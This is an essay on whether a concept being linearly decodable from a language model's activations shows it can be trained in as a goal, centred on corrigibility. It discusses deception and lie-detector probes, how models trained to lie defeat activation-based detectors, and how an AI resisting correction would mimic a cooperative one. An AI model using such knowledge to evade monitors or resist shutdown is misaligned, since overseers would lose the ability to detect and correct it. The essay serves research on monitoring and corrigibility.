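# What linear decodability of a concept does and does not show about its learnability

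## The inference from reading a concept to training it as a goal

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers while it processes a text. A concept such as deception is linearly decodable when a simple classifier can use a weighted sum of the activations to predict well whether the concept applies, even on texts not used to fit the classifier. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted such classifiers in one open model for three concepts that matter to AI safety: deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's stated belief over the accurate answer.

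Some people further infer that if a concept already exists in a model in such an accessible form, training should be able to make it the model's goal reliably and with little effort. This inference matters for corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to accept and support correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, because one proposal for building powerful AI more safely depends on training in that disposition.

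### Probes, steering vectors and fine-tuning

The classifier in question is a linear probe. It consists of one weight per activation and a threshold. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model processes an assistant's reply, one layer computes the activations (0.8, −0.2, 1.5), and the probe's weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The score is

2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.55.

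With a threshold of 1, the probe labels this reply "accepts correction". Another reply, with activations (−0.3, 0.9, 0.4), scores −1.3 and gets the label "resists correction". Researchers often want a probability instead of a yes or no, and *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) has the usual formula for it:

P(concept | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, b is the threshold with its sign reversed, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy example, b is −1 and the two replies score about 0.82 and 0.09.

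The researcher fits the probe's weights to labelled examples while the network stays frozen. The labelling takes care, as Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe shows. They put each of 306 true facts into the model twice, once with an instruction that the assistant is honest and once with an instruction that it is deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and gave the probe only the activations over the truncated fact. The truncated text is the same in both versions, so the model must have carried any difference the probe detects forward from the instruction. The researcher can then fit the weights with logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the two groups, or average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.

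That difference of averages can also serve as a steering vector, which is added to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour toward a concept. Suppose the average activations are (0.6, −0.1, 1.2) for replies that accept correction and (−0.4, 0.7, 0.4) for replies that resist it. The difference is (1.0, −0.8, 0.8). Adding it to the resisting reply above gives (0.7, 0.1, 1.2), and the probe's score rises from −1.3 to 1.9, past the threshold. The score rises simply because the vector has a positive dot product with the probe's weights. The experiment tests whether the model now writes something different. Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector so that adding it once moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average with it, and then try multiples from −2 to 2.

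Probing and steering leave a model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Removing a steering vector restores the original model, whereas every run after fine-tuning uses the new weights. Arguing from decodability to trainability therefore means using evidence about a frozen network to predict which way training would move its weights.

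### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "corrigibility" to the technical literature. It defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives that rational agents have to resist. These incentives exist because an agent pursuing almost any goal will serve that goal worse if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. More recent work keeps the core of the definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), for instance, counts goals as corrigible when they allow changes that people request through designated channels.

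The dispute depends on what "goal" means. Here it means a disposition to choose actions by whether they serve a particular end, including in situations unlike training. A model that consistently agrees to shutdown in conversation but works around it halfway through a long task does not have corrigibility as a goal in this sense.

In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Max Harms (2024) proposed making corrigibility the only goal of early powerful AI. Harms regards corrigibility as one simple property that leads to obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down. Human values are a much harder target because they are partly tacit and shift with context and over time. If training can hit simple concepts more easily, where "simple" roughly means having a short description, then corrigibility is the better target. Harms also expected near-misses to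 be easier to fix with corrigibility, because an almost corrigible AI should help its makers correct what is still wrong, while an AI with almost the right values has a reason to defend the wrong part.

Harms claims only that existing training methods should get AIs to emulate corrigible behaviour fairly well, "at least within familiar settings", and would rather the world stopped developing such systems altogether. Harms has since reported that the proposal's mathematical measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically", and now sees a serious flaw in the idea that nearly corrigible AIs would tend to become fully corrigible.

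The blogger Peter McCluskey restated the proposal for a wider audience in December 2024. He believed, and said Harms did too, that trainers who clearly understand corrigibility can train a language model to understand it fairly robustly. He also said he was fairly uncertain how hard it would be to do this correctly, and worried that people who try to describe corrigibility keep arriving at different concepts.

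In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) observe that language models pick up unhelpful associations with the word "corrigibility" in pretraining, including ethical reasoning and balancing many stakeholders' concerns. They therefore use a made-up synonym, "anapartistic", and clarify its meaning with cases. In one case, the person in charge tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure because the agent is serving something other than that person's power to correct it. Many people would call it good judgement, so a probe fitted to their labels might do very well and still track a neighbouring concept, something like considerate helpfulness. Potham and Harms hypothesise that corrigibility's simplicity will keep it robust as models grow, and they treat this as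 a question for experiment.

McCluskey's formulation also leaves a gap between understanding a concept and having it as a goal. A model understands corrigibility if it can predict what a corrigible agent would do, whereas having corrigibility as a goal means doing those things.

### The inference and its five claims

There is a serious argument that the gap between reading a concept and training it as a goal is small. It holds that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, has already built the concept, because a model can't predict stories and manuals about tools, orders and off-switches without something like it. Fine-tuning then only has to connect behaviour to that concept, which is a small change and so should take little data.

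Natural selection could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because none of them had the concept, so they evolved stand-ins such as a taste for sugar. A language model already has the relevant concept when fine-tuning begins. The argument is that there is therefore no obvious reason for gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to improve the model's score, to produce a stand-in instead.

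Some current theory also supports the inference. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes language models as learning to simulate many characters during pretraining, after which further training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is roughly right, and if one of those characters is corrigible, then training has to select and refine that character, which sounds much easier than building it from nothing.

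The argument runs together several claims that can come apart:

1. Information about the concept is present in the model's activations.
2. The concept is linearly decodable from them.
3. The model's behaviour depends on it.
4. Fine-tuning would lead the model to adopt this concept, rather than a competing feature that earns the same reward on most training examples.
5. The concept would then hold as a goal, in new situations and under further training.

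Claim 2 implies claim 1, but not the reverse. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, and a concept applies exactly when they differ. The activations determine whether the concept applies, but no linear probe can detect it by comparing a weighted sum of them with a threshold. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, while their sum would have to be at or below it. This is only possible if the threshold is negative, and then the probe gives a false positive when both activations are 0.

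A probe's accuracy on fresh examples is direct evidence for claim 2, but the strength of that evidence depends on which examples are used. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, where the probe works on new inputs of the kind it was fitted on, from strong decodability, where it also works, without refitting, on inputs that the researchers have deliberately altered. Even strong decodability does not show whether the model uses the signal to make decisions. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

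Steering is such an intervention, and it supports part of claim 3. If adding the vector changes what the model writes, then the output responds to changes along that direction. This does not show that the model relies on the direction without steering, since adding the vector may produce activations that never occur otherwise. The best vector for detecting a concept is also not always the best one for steering. For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave better detectors and differences of averages gave better steering vectors. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed.

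Claims 4 and 5 are about what training would do, and neither tool trains the model. The most encouraging link between a measurement on a frozen model and a training result comes from a study of factual knowledge, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which covers eleven models and 70 factual relations. The researchers measured how linearly readable each relation was, used a random one-to-one mapping to build a new relation on top of it, fine-tuned the model on the new relation, and tested how well it generalised. In one small model, the correlation between readability before fine-tuning and generalisation afterwards averaged 0.93 over three runs. The link also held when they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts.

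This is evidence that linear readability can predict what fine-tuning will build on. But the model's main alternative there was presumably to memorise the new facts one at a time, which would show up as poor generalisation. When the target is corrigibility, the alternatives include other concepts that generalise well, but to the wrong behaviour. Training examples in which an assistant accepts correction usually also show it being polite and agreeing with the user. A model that adopted agreeableness would score just as well on nearly all of them, and would behave differently from a corrigible one only where supporting correction means telling the user something unwelcome. Agreeableness is very likely decodable too, so decodability does not show which of the two the model would adopt.

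### Symbols and referents

Sceptics had a quicker reply, which goes back to early demonstrations with chatbots. Typically, a user types that they need to shut the model down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is all right. The model answers that of course it is, and that it will not resist. Some observers took this as corrigibility. John Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, objected that nobody had tried to shut anything down. A user who wanted to do that would press a reset button or kill the process on the server. The user's message is a symbol for a shutdown and the model's answer is a symbol for compliance, but the demonstration contains no actual shutdown or compliance.

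Wentworth also sketched a test he would accept. It uses a language model running as an agent, whose written plans become commands that a computer executes. The tester gives the agent a task, pauses it partway, and inserts a line where its observations normally appear, stating that the user is trying to shut it down. The tester then lets the agent continue and checks whether it plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan. Wentworth would count a good result as clear evidence of some corrigibility in that system. It would be little evidence about other systems built on the same model, and none about the dangers that worry him most, which do not show in outward behaviour.

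The objection seems right to me for chat transcripts, but it is somewhat weaker when a model's words directly trigger its actions.

A model needs the concept of accepting correction to write a convincing robot that submits to its makers, or one that sabotages its own off-switch. A probe that reads the concept accurately in both stories shows that the model represents the concept when writing characters, but it doesn't show how the model itself would act if someone tried to shut it off.

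None of this refutes the strong form of the inference. Its defenders can grant that the untrained model is not corrigible and still hold that a little fine-tuning would make it so. But the distinction also matters for claim 4. If the fine-tuning examples reward a model for what it writes about being corrected, then "says that it accepts correction" is a competing feature, because it earns the same reward as "accepts correction" on every example where no one attempts a shutdown.

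## How a probe can succeed when the model has learned little about the concept

Suppose a linear probe correctly sorts 98% of an assistant's replies into those that accept correction and those that resist it. The probe could reach that score by memorising its examples, by combining features that an untrained network would have supplied just as well, or by detecting politeness. None of these requires the model to have learned something close to corrigibility and to represent it in an easily readable form, though that is the natural explanation. Researchers have controls for all three, but a probe that passes one can still fail another.

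### Fitting labels that mean nothing

One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the open model that Bajwa and Poesio probed, has 4,096 activations for each word or word fragment. A probe fitted to 2,000 labelled replies therefore has about two adjustable weights per reply. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out what share of the possible ways to label a set of examples a linear classifier can fit, given its number of weights.

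Take p points in N dimensions, and assume that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide the points into two classes. The number of these divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce without error is

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each existing division remains possible with at least one label for the new point. If a boundary that produces the division can pass through the new point, a tiny shift will put the point on either side, so both labels are possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) divisions allow both labels. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the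 sum above.

A probe's threshold counts as one more dimension, so a probe on two activations has N = 3. In the earlier example, the concept applies exactly when two activations, each 0 or 1, differ. There are four points, so a linear probe can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it can't produce are "the activations differ" and "the activations match".

When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and equals 2^p. A probe on 4,096 activations can therefore fit 2,000 replies perfectly even if the researcher chose the labels by tossing a coin. The limit is abrupt. With 7,900 points, a boundary can still produce more than 99.9% of all labellings, with 8,192 exactly half, and with 8,500 fewer than one in 2,000.

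Real activations may not be in general position, and researchers usually penalise large weights. Either can prevent a probe from fitting its training examples perfectly. Even so, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had only about 490 training examples, and at this scale accuracy on them is almost no evidence that the model has learned the concept.

The basic safeguard is to test a probe on examples that were not used to fit it, since a probe that has memorised coin tosses will predict only about half of new tosses correctly. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read parity (whether a count is odd or even) from small networks trained on that task, with at least 99.97% accuracy. When the researchers swapped labels between whole sequences and fitted new probes, average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

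### Memorising that also pays on new examples

High accuracy on held-out examples is not enough to show that a model has learned a concept if those examples share parts with the training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by probing ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorised a label for each word would do well on sentences it had never seen.

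In their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used the same label wherever the word appeared. The labels have no grammatical content, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and recalling its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

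A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. The linear probe was much more selective, although its 71.2% accuracy on random labels suggests that it could memorise too.

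Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's basic word representations. A linear probe scored almost as well on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second trained layer (96.6%), but selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, against 31.4 for the trained layer. They conclude that probes on the untrained network relied far more on recognising individual words.

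Selectivity can mislead because a high score on a control task may partly reflect the activations and not just the probe. Activations carry the identity of each word, so they may help with random labels, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on the random labels even though another test in the same paper had indicated that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that replaces accuracy with a count of bits.

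A control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and fitted new probes to the shuffled labels. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

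In a corrigibility dataset, the scenario would probably be what repeats. Suppose a researcher writes 40 stories about shutdown, has a model paraphrase each one 50 times, and most stories end the same way in every version. A random split puts versions of the same story in both the training and test sets, so the probe can score well by recognising the story. A control task that gives each story a random label can measure how well the probe does this, but holding out whole stories is the better remedy.

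### Features that nobody trained

A concept can be linearly decodable from the activations of an untrained network, which has random weights and has learned nothing. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, note that several studies had found random representations as good as trained ones or better, and attribute this to overfitting. Overfitting is not the only reason, since the concept can be decodable even on fresh examples.

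In the earlier example, a concept applies when two binary activations, a and b, differ, and no linear probe on a and b alone can detect it. Adding a third feature, c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, makes the concept linearly decodable, because the weighted sum a + b − 2c is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. If a network computes enough random functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will usually detect the concept too.

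Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general version, which follows from classical work on random features. Let z(x) be the quantity a researcher wants to read from an input x, and let f(x) be a list of d random features. As d grows, the features approach a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. If z belongs to the family of functions that this kernel can express, then for any error ε, however small, and any failure probability δ there is a width beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some matrix of weights W satisfies

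E ‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

So with enough random features, a linear probe can read out a concept the model hasn't learned. The proposition doesn't establish how many features a given concept needs, and for a concept as intricate as corrigibility, the number could be far larger than any real network has.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they knew the answer. They drew points from a square, so each input had two underlying coordinates, and passed the coordinates through 256 random cosine waves to disguise them. A two-layer network then turned the waves into features. One version of the network kept its random starting weights, while others were trained to make the coordinates readable, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

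The linear readout was scored by R-squared, the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. The untrained network reached a forward R-squared of nearly 1 at a width of about 100. From that width up, an untrained network could not be distinguished from a trained one by its probe score.

Fitting in the opposite direction does separate them. Reverse R-squared is the share of all the variation in the features that a linear function of the coordinates accounts for:

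R²(reverse) = 1 − E ‖f(x) − V z(x) − μ‖² / E ‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

where V and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. At a width of 1,024 it was 0.99 for the network trained with weight decay, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the random one. Forward R-squared was 1.000 for both trained networks. In the network with weight decay, the two coordinates are practically all that the features contain. In the random network they are a faint signal inside a large, curved structure that the probe ignores.

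The effect of weight decay fits a hypothesis that Kutluozen and colleagues had proposed. Reading a direction in which the features vary little requires large weights, so penalizing large weights pushes the coordinates towards the directions in which the features vary most. Two networks can therefore be equally easy to probe even if the concept takes up more of the representation in one than in the other.

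Reverse predictivity is one of three diagnostics they recommend. The second, spectral concentration, measures how far the directions of greatest variation are linear functions of the concept. The third, out-of-distribution generalisation, tests whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another. Low scores rule out what they call a linear world model, in which the chosen factors dominate the representation, but high scores do not prove that there is one.

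They then probed pretrained vision models for 12 position coordinates, using scenes of people and animals that they drew in two visual styles. For DINOv3-B/16, a widely used image model, forward R-squared was 0.88. For the same network with random weights, it was 0.33, or 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty for that network. So training clearly did improve decodability at realistic widths. Reverse R-squared was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. When they moved a probe from one style to the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one.

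The results are somewhat less clear across models and datasets. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R-squared than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse R-squared (0.169 against 0.257). On two standard benchmarks, pretraining raised the forward score and lowered the reverse score. Kutluozen and colleagues place pretrained vision models between the two extremes of their simulation.

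These results are about vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work. A language model represents a great many things, so any single concept presumably accounts for little of the variation in its activations, and a low reverse R-squared for corrigibility would not be surprising. Kutluozen and colleagues also concede that reverse R-squared undervalues concepts stored along weak or rarely active directions. For corrigibility, the more useful checks are probably the comparison with an untrained copy of the same network and the transfer test.

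### Labels that coincide with something else

A probe can also track a property that the model represents other than the labelled one. Suppose that 90% of the accepting replies in a balanced dataset are polite and 90% of the resisting ones are curt. A probe that detects only politeness scores 90% on both the training replies and new ones like them. It can also pass the random-label control, because detecting politeness doesn't require memorising individual replies. It would score 10% on a test set with the pairing reversed.

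Truth probes failed in much this way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reimplemented an existing method on the activations of LLaMA 30B. They trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies, then tested them on a topic left out of training. Last-layer probes were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but 40.8% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

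This failure can occur without the extra capacity of their probes, which were small neural networks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found it with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the probes to plain statements that a city is in a country. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, meaning that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would do the same.

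Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data will not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do as well on them as a probe for truth. The same problem arises with corrigibility, because the easiest replies to label are those that obviously comply or sabotage. Labellers are likely to disagree about cases like the donated pantry food, which would distinguish corrigibility from similar concepts.

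A probe can also succeed because the label is predictable from the wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that a classifier gets from simple features of the input. Published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while a classifier that used only short word sequences scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so these scores can't show whether the model represents them.

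Deception probes show how much depends on the choice of examples:

- *Position* (2026) reports that existing probes often raise false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation.
- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and names the make-up of their training data as the biggest difference between them.
- Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variation in performance to the pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive text. They take this as a sign that the instructions capture deceptive intent, but it also means that a researcher who picks a different pair may get a rather different probe.

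*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that many supposed concept directions in question answering track the model's own distribution over possible answers, such as how strongly it favours one of them. On a questionnaire about shutdown, a "corrigibility" direction might therefore measure only how strongly the model favours one answer.

### Corrigibility data that would separate the candidates

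A corrigibility probe may instead be detecting a competing feature, such as politeness or obedience. Discriminating examples, where corrigibility and the competing feature imply different labels, can expose this.

| Competing feature | Why it goes with accepting correction | Discriminating example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness | Writers tend to make cooperative assistants courteous | An assistant curtly confirms a shutdown and stops; another apologises warmly and keeps running |
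| Obedience | Corrections usually arrive as orders | A stranger orders the assistant to disable its off-switch, and it declines |
| Self-deprecation | An assistant that accepts correction often adds that it may be wrong | An assistant is sure of its plan and stops anyway; another calls itself fallible and carries on |
| Agreement | Accepting a correction usually sounds like agreeing | An assistant tells its developer that a correction which the developer thinks worked has failed |

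Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data are a good model for a corrigibility dataset. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who happens to be right. These replies read just like sycophancy, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them. A corrigibility dataset should also hide from the probe any instruction to accept or resist correction, as Bajwa and Poesio did with the instruction to be honest or deceptive.

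Obedience is the hardest concept to separate from corrigibility because the two overlap. An obedience probe could give the same answers as a corrigibility probe on thousands of ordinary requests but a different one when a stranger asks for the off-switch. Lying and deception have a similar relationship. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which makes a truth probe a poor substitute for a deception probe.

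The easiest way to get contrasting replies is to instruct a model to play a corrigible or an incorrigible assistant, but a probe may then detect the role that the instruction set up. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models that its researchers had trained to lie. When a prompt asked for the lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. A corrigibility probe fitted to instructed role-play likewise needs to be tested on models that resist correction without being told to.

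### The reply from truth probes that transfer

Defenders of probing can answer that most of these failures come from early layers or narrow data, and that better probes pass the hard tests. The evidence on truth supports them to a fair extent. In the study by Poulis and colleagues, the reversal on negated statements disappears in the middle layers, where a probe fitted only to plain statements also works well on negated ones. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and one unaffected by negation accounts for about 10%. By the middle layers, the unaffected direction dominates. The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, which was designed to handle negation, was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

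Garg's text-only floor makes the point more sharply. Truth probes fitted to comparisons of numbers show little when tested on more comparisons of numbers, because wording alone predicts those labels with 97% to 99% accuracy. But the same probes reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the text-only classifier scored 0.49. Garg expresses such results as the share of the available room above the floor:

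(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

These probes very likely detect something close to truth, at least for simple factual statements, because no obvious shallow property of number comparisons would also pick out correct translations.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four but missed sycophantic lies. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a general direction does exist in that model, but a researcher with only one kind of data would not have found it.

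### What a good result supports, and what a failure leaves open

To deserve similar trust, a corrigibility probe would have to beat a text-only classifier and a probe on an untrained copy of the network, do poorly on random labels, and stay accurate on discriminating examples from scenarios and formats not used to fit it. Those results would be strong evidence that training had given the model linearly decodable information about corrigibility, or about something that matches it on every case tested.

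A probe needs a separate test on each input format. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) examined 46 vision models and found a consistent direction for the change from two to three within each kind of image, including dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. A direction from one kind of image carried over detectably to another in only 46.9% of cases, though models with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to share them more across kinds. A corrigibility probe that works on chat transcripts might likewise fail on the logs of an agent running commands.

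Even a probe that transfers to every setting shows only what a researcher can read from the activations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), for example, treats predicting a small model's shutdown responses separately from evidence gained by intervening, and does not take its classifier's input scores as evidence of motives.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the concept is missing. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes linearly decodable much later in the network than the truth of simple facts. The concept may need a nonlinear probe, which Immer and colleagues found to be the better choice for some tasks on the language model BERT. Or the test data may contain less information about the concept. In a simulation by Garg, the best R-squared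 achievable from the inputs fell from 0.82 to 0.47 on new data. The probe's R-squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which could be mistaken for a sign of a worse representation, but it was still about four-fifths of the best achievable score.

The researcher may also have defined the concept in the wrong terms. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty scored 0.74. Garg scored 0.80 using only which player had placed each disc, ignoring any later flips. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe scored 0.99. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move. Colour therefore depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match, which a linear probe on those two facts cannot detect.

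Corrigibility could have the same form. A model might represent whether the assistant complies with a request to change its off-switch, and separately whether the person asking has the authority to make that request. The corrigible response is to comply if the person has that authority and to decline otherwise. A linear probe for "responds corrigibly" could fail on a model that represents both facts.

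## Whether a decodable concept guides behaviour

A system can represent something accurately without being disposed to bring it about. A model that moderates a forum has to represent rudeness to flag it, but may still write polite replies. Similarly, a negotiator keeps track of what the other side wants without wanting it too.

The gap between representing a concept and being guided by it is a particular problem for corrigibility, because an AI that tried to avoid correction would need to represent correction at least as well as one that accepted it. It would have to detect that someone was about to change its weights, distinguish a real shutdown from a test, and predict what a cooperative assistant would say so that it could imitate one. A probe for "someone is trying to correct the assistant" should therefore work well on either system.

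### From correlation to use

Philosophers of mind have long held that correlation is not enough for representation. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them to keep track of time. On Fred Dretske's account, an internal state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. It gets this function when learning gives the state control over some movement because it indicates that condition. Ruth Millikan focuses on the consumer, the part of the system that takes the state as input and can do its job properly only if the state matches the world.

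On both accounts, the model itself must use the signal, so decoding it with a researcher's linear probe is not enough. To show that a concept guides behaviour, one has to show that the model acts differently because of the signal. Even this does not by itself show that the model has a goal involving the concept. The moderation model, for example, uses its representation of rudeness only to decide what to flag.

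*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* measures some of this in robot policies, the models that choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Let z be the activations at one layer for an input x, and let ζ(x) be the quantity that a linear probe with weights w predicts from z. Weak decodability, as before, requires only that the probe have low error on new inputs of the same kind. Strong decodability also requires the same probe to predict ζ(T(x)) accurately, where T(x) is x altered so that the true value changes, for instance by replacing "pear" with "apple" in the instruction.

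For steerability, they leave the input alone and edit the activations:

z̃ = z + [(ζ(T(x)) − ζ(x)) / ‖w‖²] w

This moves z along the probe's weights just far enough that the probe outputs the new value. The quantity is steerable if the model then behaves as it would if its input were T(x).

The earlier toy probe, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), illustrates the edit. It scored 2.55 on a reply that accepts correction and −1.3 on one that resists it. Dividing the difference, 3.85, by ‖w‖², which is 5.25, gives about 0.73, so the edit adds 0.73 times the weights to the resisting reply's activations. This changes them from (−0.3, 0.9, 0.4) to about (1.17, 0.17, 0.77) and raises the probe's score to 2.55. As with the earlier steering vector, the new score follows from the arithmetic, so only what the model does next is evidence about whether the concept guides its behaviour.

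### Robots that encode the instruction and ignore it

In that study, the researchers probed for task progress, defined as the share of a task's time still remaining. A probe on the first language layer of the policy π0.5 predicted it with an R-squared of 0.95. When the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably been relying on the images alone. A probe on a later layer did respond to the swap, but only after they added swapped instructions to its training data, and its R-squared on ordinary inputs was just 0.33. The swap was an easier test for this probe than the definition suggests, because the probe had already seen that kind of change in training.

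Editing the first layer so that the probe read 20% further progress did not steer the robot. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not resemble those from a later stage of the task. I would not put much weight on this result, because it covers one direction, one layer and one strength, and the direction came from the early layer, where the probe's reading had not depended on the instruction. The cameras also still showed the arm's actual position, so even a policy that relied on its estimate of progress might correctly have kept acting for the current stage.

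In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took scenes that four robot policies already handled well and changed only the object named in the instruction. For example, a policy trained to put the ketchup in the basket might be told to pick up the milk, which was also visible and within reach. They then recorded which object the policy made a committed attempt to reach.

| Policy | Setting | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
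| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, linear probes identified the newly named object with almost perfect accuracy, both before and after fine-tuning for these tasks. The robots reached for the ketchup even when the probes could decode "milk" from their activations.

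The probes' near-perfect accuracy is less surprising given that they read the average activations over the words of the instruction, which included "milk". The result shows that fine-tuning had not erased the word, but it does not necessarily show that the policy had formed anything like an intention to fetch the milk. A corrigibility probe on a chat transcript has the same weakness if the user states outright that a correction is under way.

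The policies still used language, but how much depended on the task. On simulated tasks that differ mainly in their goals, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. On tasks that differ in the object, the same change cut it only from 98.2% to 64.9%. The policies probably learned to use language where they needed it. In many robot datasets, each scene always comes with the same target, so a policy can choose the target from the scene alone and do just as well in training. The policies came to rely on the scene even though the named object was linearly decodable before fine-tuning began.

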